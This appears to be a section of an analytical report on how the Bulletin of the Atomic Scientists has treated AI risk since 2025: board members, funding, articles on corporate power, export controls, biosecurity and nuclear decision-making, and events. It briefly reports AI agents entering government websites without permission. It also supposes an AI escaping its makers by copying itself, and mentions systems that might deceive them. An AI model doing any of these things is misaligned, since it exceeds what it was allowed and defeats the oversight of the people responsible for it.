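Ball's point may matter more for Jeffrey Lewis, one of the board's newest members. The Bulletin announced his appointment and Herbert Lin's in June 2026 in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board*. Lewis is an expert on nuclear weapons in Asia who also serves on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A red team looks for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in a system. Lewis should know better than most board members what the newest models can do, but he will also help judge the danger of a technology that Anthropic sells. The Bulletin disclosed the role but did not say how it would handle a conflict of interest. Bell praised his knowledge of nuclear risks and his skill at explaining them.

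Lin is returning to the board, where he served from 2016 to 2025. He spoke for it on disruptive technologies in January 2025, when it called existential risk from AI alone "highly speculative". The press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), quoted him asking whether AI should support nuclear decisions at all, even if a human always makes the final one. He and Slovic have since argued that AI could help start a nuclear war without being superintelligent. Bell called him "an existential risk polymath" and mentioned his work on how AI affects nuclear escalation. Both appointments strengthen the board's expertise on AI and nuclear weapons, and neither man is known mainly for work on misalignment.

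Holz had become more emphatic by September 2026, when he called AI an extremely urgent threat, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that cites American media reports of 25 September. His exact words may have been different, since the phrase has been translated from English into Chinese and back. He compared the power of AI to that of the atom. Asked about researchers who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, he was glad that people worldwide could finally start discussing such risks.

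That question probably referred to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Ball reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, in support of a colleague who had resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence. 凤凰网 also lists other recent events, including AI agents entering government websites without permission and a China-US agreement to set up talks on superintelligence. The board can date each of these events, so it will have more evidence about loss of control when it next sets the Clock, in January 2027.

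## AI in the Bulletin's articles and events since 2025

The Science and Security Board's members must agree on the view of AI it publishes once a year, but the writers whose articles the Bulletin publishes year-round can disagree with one another. Since February 2025 they have written mostly about what companies and governments do with AI, and much less about systems that nobody can control.

### The power of technology companies

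In October 2025 the Bulletin began a year-long series on how the people and organisations developing AI are gaining control over governments, information, energy and the arms industry. It announced the series in a newsletter, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), and credited the Future of Life Institute with supporting it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

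Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, chose the same theme for her review of 2025, on how "Big Tech redefined governance and the economy", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' New Year newsletter (2026). The Bulletin's annual report gave AI-assisted surveillance as one example. Another was DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, which gained access to government databases holding personal information on millions of people. This access would be worrying even without AI, but AI makes such records much quicker to search and combine.

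Other articles were about the business of AI. Jeremy Hsu reported that economists and immigration experts feared a new American visa fee would drive away the foreign researchers on whom US AI depends. People who think AI is developing dangerously fast might welcome the fee. In *When It All Comes Crashing Down*, published in December, Hsu (2025) described a trillion-dollar bet on generative AI and warned that it might be a bubble, with energy-intensive infrastructure and costs for the rest of society if it burst. AI could still work and do harm even if investors have overpaid for it.

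By June 2026 the series was covering export controls. That month, foreign nationals inside and outside the United States lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) argued that the usual export rules suit such models poorly, because controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, but anyone with a file can copy it and send it abroad.

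This complicates the idea that governments can keep AI under control by regulating the companies and hardware behind it. Sherman's evidence suggests that they should expect more success with chips than with models. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still cut off its customers, but no government can recall every copy of a model that has been stolen or published. Sherman was writing about trade, but the same ease of copying would also help an AI system trying to escape its makers.

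### The anniversary issue

For its eightieth anniversary in December 2025, the Bulletin printed its magazine for the first time since 2008. The contents page, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *December 2025* (2025), lists twelve new essays, besides the introductions, in the sections on the Bulletin's main subjects. Four were on disruptive technology, as many as on nuclear matters and twice as many as on climate change or biosecurity. AI also came up in the biosecurity section and in a nuclear essay on misperception during crises. That is a much larger share than Mecklin described in 2020, though one issue about the future is a small sample.

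The essay that bears most directly on the Bulletin's role is "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk" by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an expert on AI governance at the University of Cambridge. He argues that AI is already capable enough to create new global risks and worsen existing ones. Some of the world's most powerful companies are driving its development, and governments are competing over it. He therefore thinks the need for independent voices on the science, risks and governance of AI has never been greater, and that the Bulletin is well placed to be one.

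In her introduction to the section, Goudarzi (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying there is "nowhere near a consensus view" among experts on AI's next decade, and that this amounts to "a radical uncertainty overlaid on our global future". He takes the disagreement as a reason to pay closer attention, whereas in 2024 the board cited much the same disagreement when it declined to treat AI as an existential threat by itself.

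His argument holds only if, besides the disagreement, the worst outcomes are likely enough to matter and early preparation would do some good. Otherwise the Bulletin would have to worry about every disputed danger. Many people who doubt that AI will reach human level would accept the second condition but dispute the first. Goudarzi presents both views without taking a side. Some writers expect human-level AI soon, while others think current methods will not get there and that the hype distracts from harms already happening.

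Abi Olvera, a Bulletin editorial fellow, responded to the same uncertainty by asking for a wider range of research into both the risks and benefits of AI. She argued that leaders are now making decisions about AI that could last for generations, and that researchers from many fields need to work together before these early choices become defaults. Bell had similarly argued for bringing nuclear, climate and AI experts together.

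The other two essays in the section were about information. Jacob Shapiro and Vestal McIntyre wrote that people increasingly choose to see only what they agree with, just as AI is making it easy to fake images, sound and documents. If citizens cannot agree on what happened, they have no basis for holding politicians responsible. Trenton Ford, a former editorial fellow, blamed division on the algorithms that sort people and posts on social media to keep users engaged. He thought the division was built into the design, so more civility online would not end it.

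The Bulletin gave its Leonard M. Rieser Award for 2025 to Ethan Beaty for an article on AI misinformation in emergencies. One of his examples, from the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, was a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Mecklin said the clip had increased the possibility of nuclear war. Bell did not give such a concrete account of how AI could lead to a nuclear crisis in her interviews that year. Mecklin did not mention anyone in either government acting on the clip, so it is better evidence that such fakes circulate in a crisis than that they influence leaders.

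### Engineered viruses

The Bulletin's biosecurity writers have written about AI both as a danger and as a proposed remedy. In October 2025 James Revill examined President Trump's plan to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, and found technical and political obstacles.

In the opinion article *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) responded to recent research in which scientists had used AI to produce new viruses. She called for several layers of defence to be in place before AI-enabled weapons were undeniably advanced or had been shown to work. One layer is a fast response to outbreaks, which might deter an attacker who expected doctors to contain the disease quickly.

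Good outbreak response would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so governments have reason to pay for it even if they doubt the threat from AI. Deterrence is less certain because it depends on attackers wanting a particular result and weighing their chances of getting it. It might not work on someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

### How present AI could contribute to a nuclear war

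Slovic and Lin published the Bulletin's most detailed argument about AI and nuclear weapons in October 2026. They begin with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, that people at the leading companies sincerely believed superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They then turn to today's AI, which they argue can be dangerous by worsening the errors of judgement that people already make, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends any harm.

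One of these errors is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep up with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin illustrate it with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could choose to continue it or to end it sooner, with no more American deaths, by a nuclear strike on a major city. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, 27.6 percent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

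The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but the share choosing one strike or the other rose to 40 percent. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable.

The fall to 5.1 percent is weaker evidence about numbing than it looks. Both strikes would end the war, so anyone willing to use a nuclear weapon had an obvious reason to choose the one with fewer deaths. The rise to 40 percent is more troubling, because adding a worse option should not make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. The rise suggests that whoever draws up a leader's list of options can influence the decision. Slovic and Lin make this point about a Pentagon review intended to give the president more nuclear options, and it would apply equally to an AI system that helped write the list.

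But the experiment did not involve AI, and its subjects were members of the public answering a questionnaire. It supports the first half of the argument, that people judge mass death badly even when they have accurate figures. For the second half, Slovic and Lin rely on reasoning and on an imagined military exercise. In the exercise, an AI system detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and an uncertain, worried official suspects that the other side is preparing something. Because the detection is correct, a more accurate system would not help.

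The argument therefore casts doubt on the common reassurance that AI will be safe in nuclear command and control once it is reliable enough. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails to protect leaders from their own worst impulses. An experiment could test their claim about AI much more directly by putting officers through a simulated crisis with and without a flood of AI-generated reports.

### What gets most attention, and what gets least

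Judging by these articles, corporate power and disinformation get the most attention, followed by nuclear decisions, biological weapons, and lastly misalignment. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes about catastrophic AI risk in general. Slovic and Lin mention machines escaping human control only to lead into another subject, and they link to a July 2023 Bulletin article for that danger.

Reporters can interview a company's former employees or trace a fake recording, but they have much less evidence to work with when the subject is a system that might one day deceive its makers. The board has the same difficulty when it sets the Clock. The Bulletin's readers also come largely for nuclear news. Its most-read article of 2025, on an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had more than 431,000 views.

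The Bulletin doesn't break down its annual figures by subject, so they don't show whether it has published more on AI since Bell arrived. The magazine's themes don't make this clear either. The September 2023 issue, published under Bronson, was about AI, but none of the 2025 issues was. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) presents the July 2026 issue as a collection of essays on doomsday films, with AI as one of four subjects. The main theme that autumn was climate science (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *November 2026*, 2026). The AI Power Trip is a substantial new commitment, but it began because of a grant as well as an editorial decision.

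### Events

Bell has been more visible at the Bulletin's events on AI than in its articles on the subject. Her essay for the anniversary issue was about nuclear weapons, but she spoke at the Bulletin's annual fundraising dinner in Chicago on 12 November 2025, which covered AI as an existential risk.

At the dinner, Bell appeared on stage with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has spent years funding work on existential risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conversations Before Midnight* (2025), the event's web page, also lists Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who founded a fundamental AI research group there. Collin Van Son, a young writer who had won the previous year's Rieser Award, joined the discussion. The Bulletin reported that the speakers made both hopeful and gloomy predictions, on subjects from jobs and creativity to global security, and that the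 evening raised more than $235,000. Two months later, the board's Clock statement covered the question of whether AI is an existential risk by itself much more briefly than the dinner had.

The webinars were closer to the articles. At the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Your Data and Your Truth in the AI Era* (2025), held in October, the speakers discussed whether AI would protect the truth or diminish it further. They included Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on the Science and Security Board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Expertise on Demand* (2026), held in April, addressed the worry that experts might come to rely on AI until they no longer had much expertise. One speaker, the librarian Andrew Gray, had published some of the first analyses suggesting that researchers were widely using AI in their papers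 without saying so.

The Bulletin held its February 2026 webinar on nuclear command and control, *Decision Time*, with the Outrider Foundation, whose chief executive used to be the Bulletin's chief digital officer. The speakers included Eduardo Sánchez Kiesslich, a Mexican diplomat who helped write the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, and a US Army officer who studies new military technology. Of the Bulletin's events, this one best matched the board's proposals, because the organisers asked which safeguards to keep and where countries might agree.

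The Bulletin met its goal of holding one webinar a month in 2025. It reported that the number of programmes grew by 160 percent. If the 2025 total was about a dozen, there were about five in 2024. Recordings had more than 55,000 views, about sixteen times the 2024 figure. These numbers cover events on every subject, including climate change and the arts, so they don't measure interest in AI specifically. The article on Iran's enrichment plant had nearly eight times as many views as all the recordings combined.

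Nobel laureates held an assembly in Rome in July 2026, and on 16 July more than a dozen of them signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. They urged world leaders to halt the arms races in both technologies. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported on the declaration in the Bulletin the next day. Bell had taken part in the Chicago meeting the year before, but it is unclear whether the Bulletin had any part in the Rome assembly beyond reporting on it.

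### The Future of Life Institute's money

The Future of Life Institute supported the webinars on truth and on expertise, as well as The AI Power Trip. Tallinn co-founded the institute, according to the Bulletin, and sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. So a co-founder of an organisation that funds some of the Bulletin's AI journalism can also advise on the Clock, though he has no vote on it.

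Before the January 2026 announcement, the Bulletin also offered advocacy groups material about the Clock for their own campaigns. It lists ten groups that used the Clock, and the institute is the only one known mainly for its work on AI.

The Bulletin publicly named the institute when it launched the series and on the web pages for both webinars. It is less clear how much the institute gave. In the year to June 2025, before the series began, the Bulletin had revenue of $3.5 million. All foundation grants together made up 19 percent of that, or about $670,000, and individual donors gave nearly twice as much. A large grant could therefore matter a good deal to a newsroom of this size, even if the Bulletin as a whole could survive without it.

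The Bulletin has a published policy on editorial independence, but its articles are better evidence that the institute's funding has not bought agreement. The institute is best known for warning about AI that humanity cannot control, while the series it supports is mainly about the power of companies. It also paid for a webinar with Mitchell, who had debated the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in public in 2023 and argued that AI is not an existential threat. Hsu's warning about a bubble and Slovic and Lin's case for worrying about present AI also do little to support the institute's main concern.

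Money can still affect which subjects an outlet covers, even if it doesn't change what any article says. A small organisation with a grant for AI will publish more about AI, and a series on technology companies having too much power helps anyone who wants governments to regulate them, as the institute does. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the Bulletin to be an independent voice, which has to mean independent of campaigners as well as companies. The listed sponsors of the dinner at which Tallinn spoke include Bell, in the lowest category, but not Tallinn, the institute or Google.

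### A new editor

In August 2026 the Bulletin named Sharon Weinberger, a longtime national security reporter, to succeed Mecklin as editor-in-chief, a job that includes maintaining that independence. The same month, Mecklin put out a call for new editorial fellows, a position Ford and Olvera had already held. The Bulletin planned to announce the new fellows in September, so Weinberger may have chosen them.

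Her own work is close to the theme of The AI Power Trip. In *I’m an optimist at heart*, a November 2026 interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, she recalled seeing advertisements for Amazon, Google and the data company Palantir beside those of traditional weapons makers at arms shows in about 2016. Her latest book, *Valley of Death*, is about the military industry that has since grown in Silicon Valley with the Pentagon's money but outside its control.

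She told the Columbia Journalism Review that the American military does not ask the head of Lockheed Martin for permission to use the company's fighter jets. Technology companies keep more control over what they sell, and she expects "more and more conflicts" between them and the Pentagon. Readers can probably expect more reporting on who controls military AI. It is harder to tell whether she will also commission more on AI that neither the companies nor the Pentagon could control.
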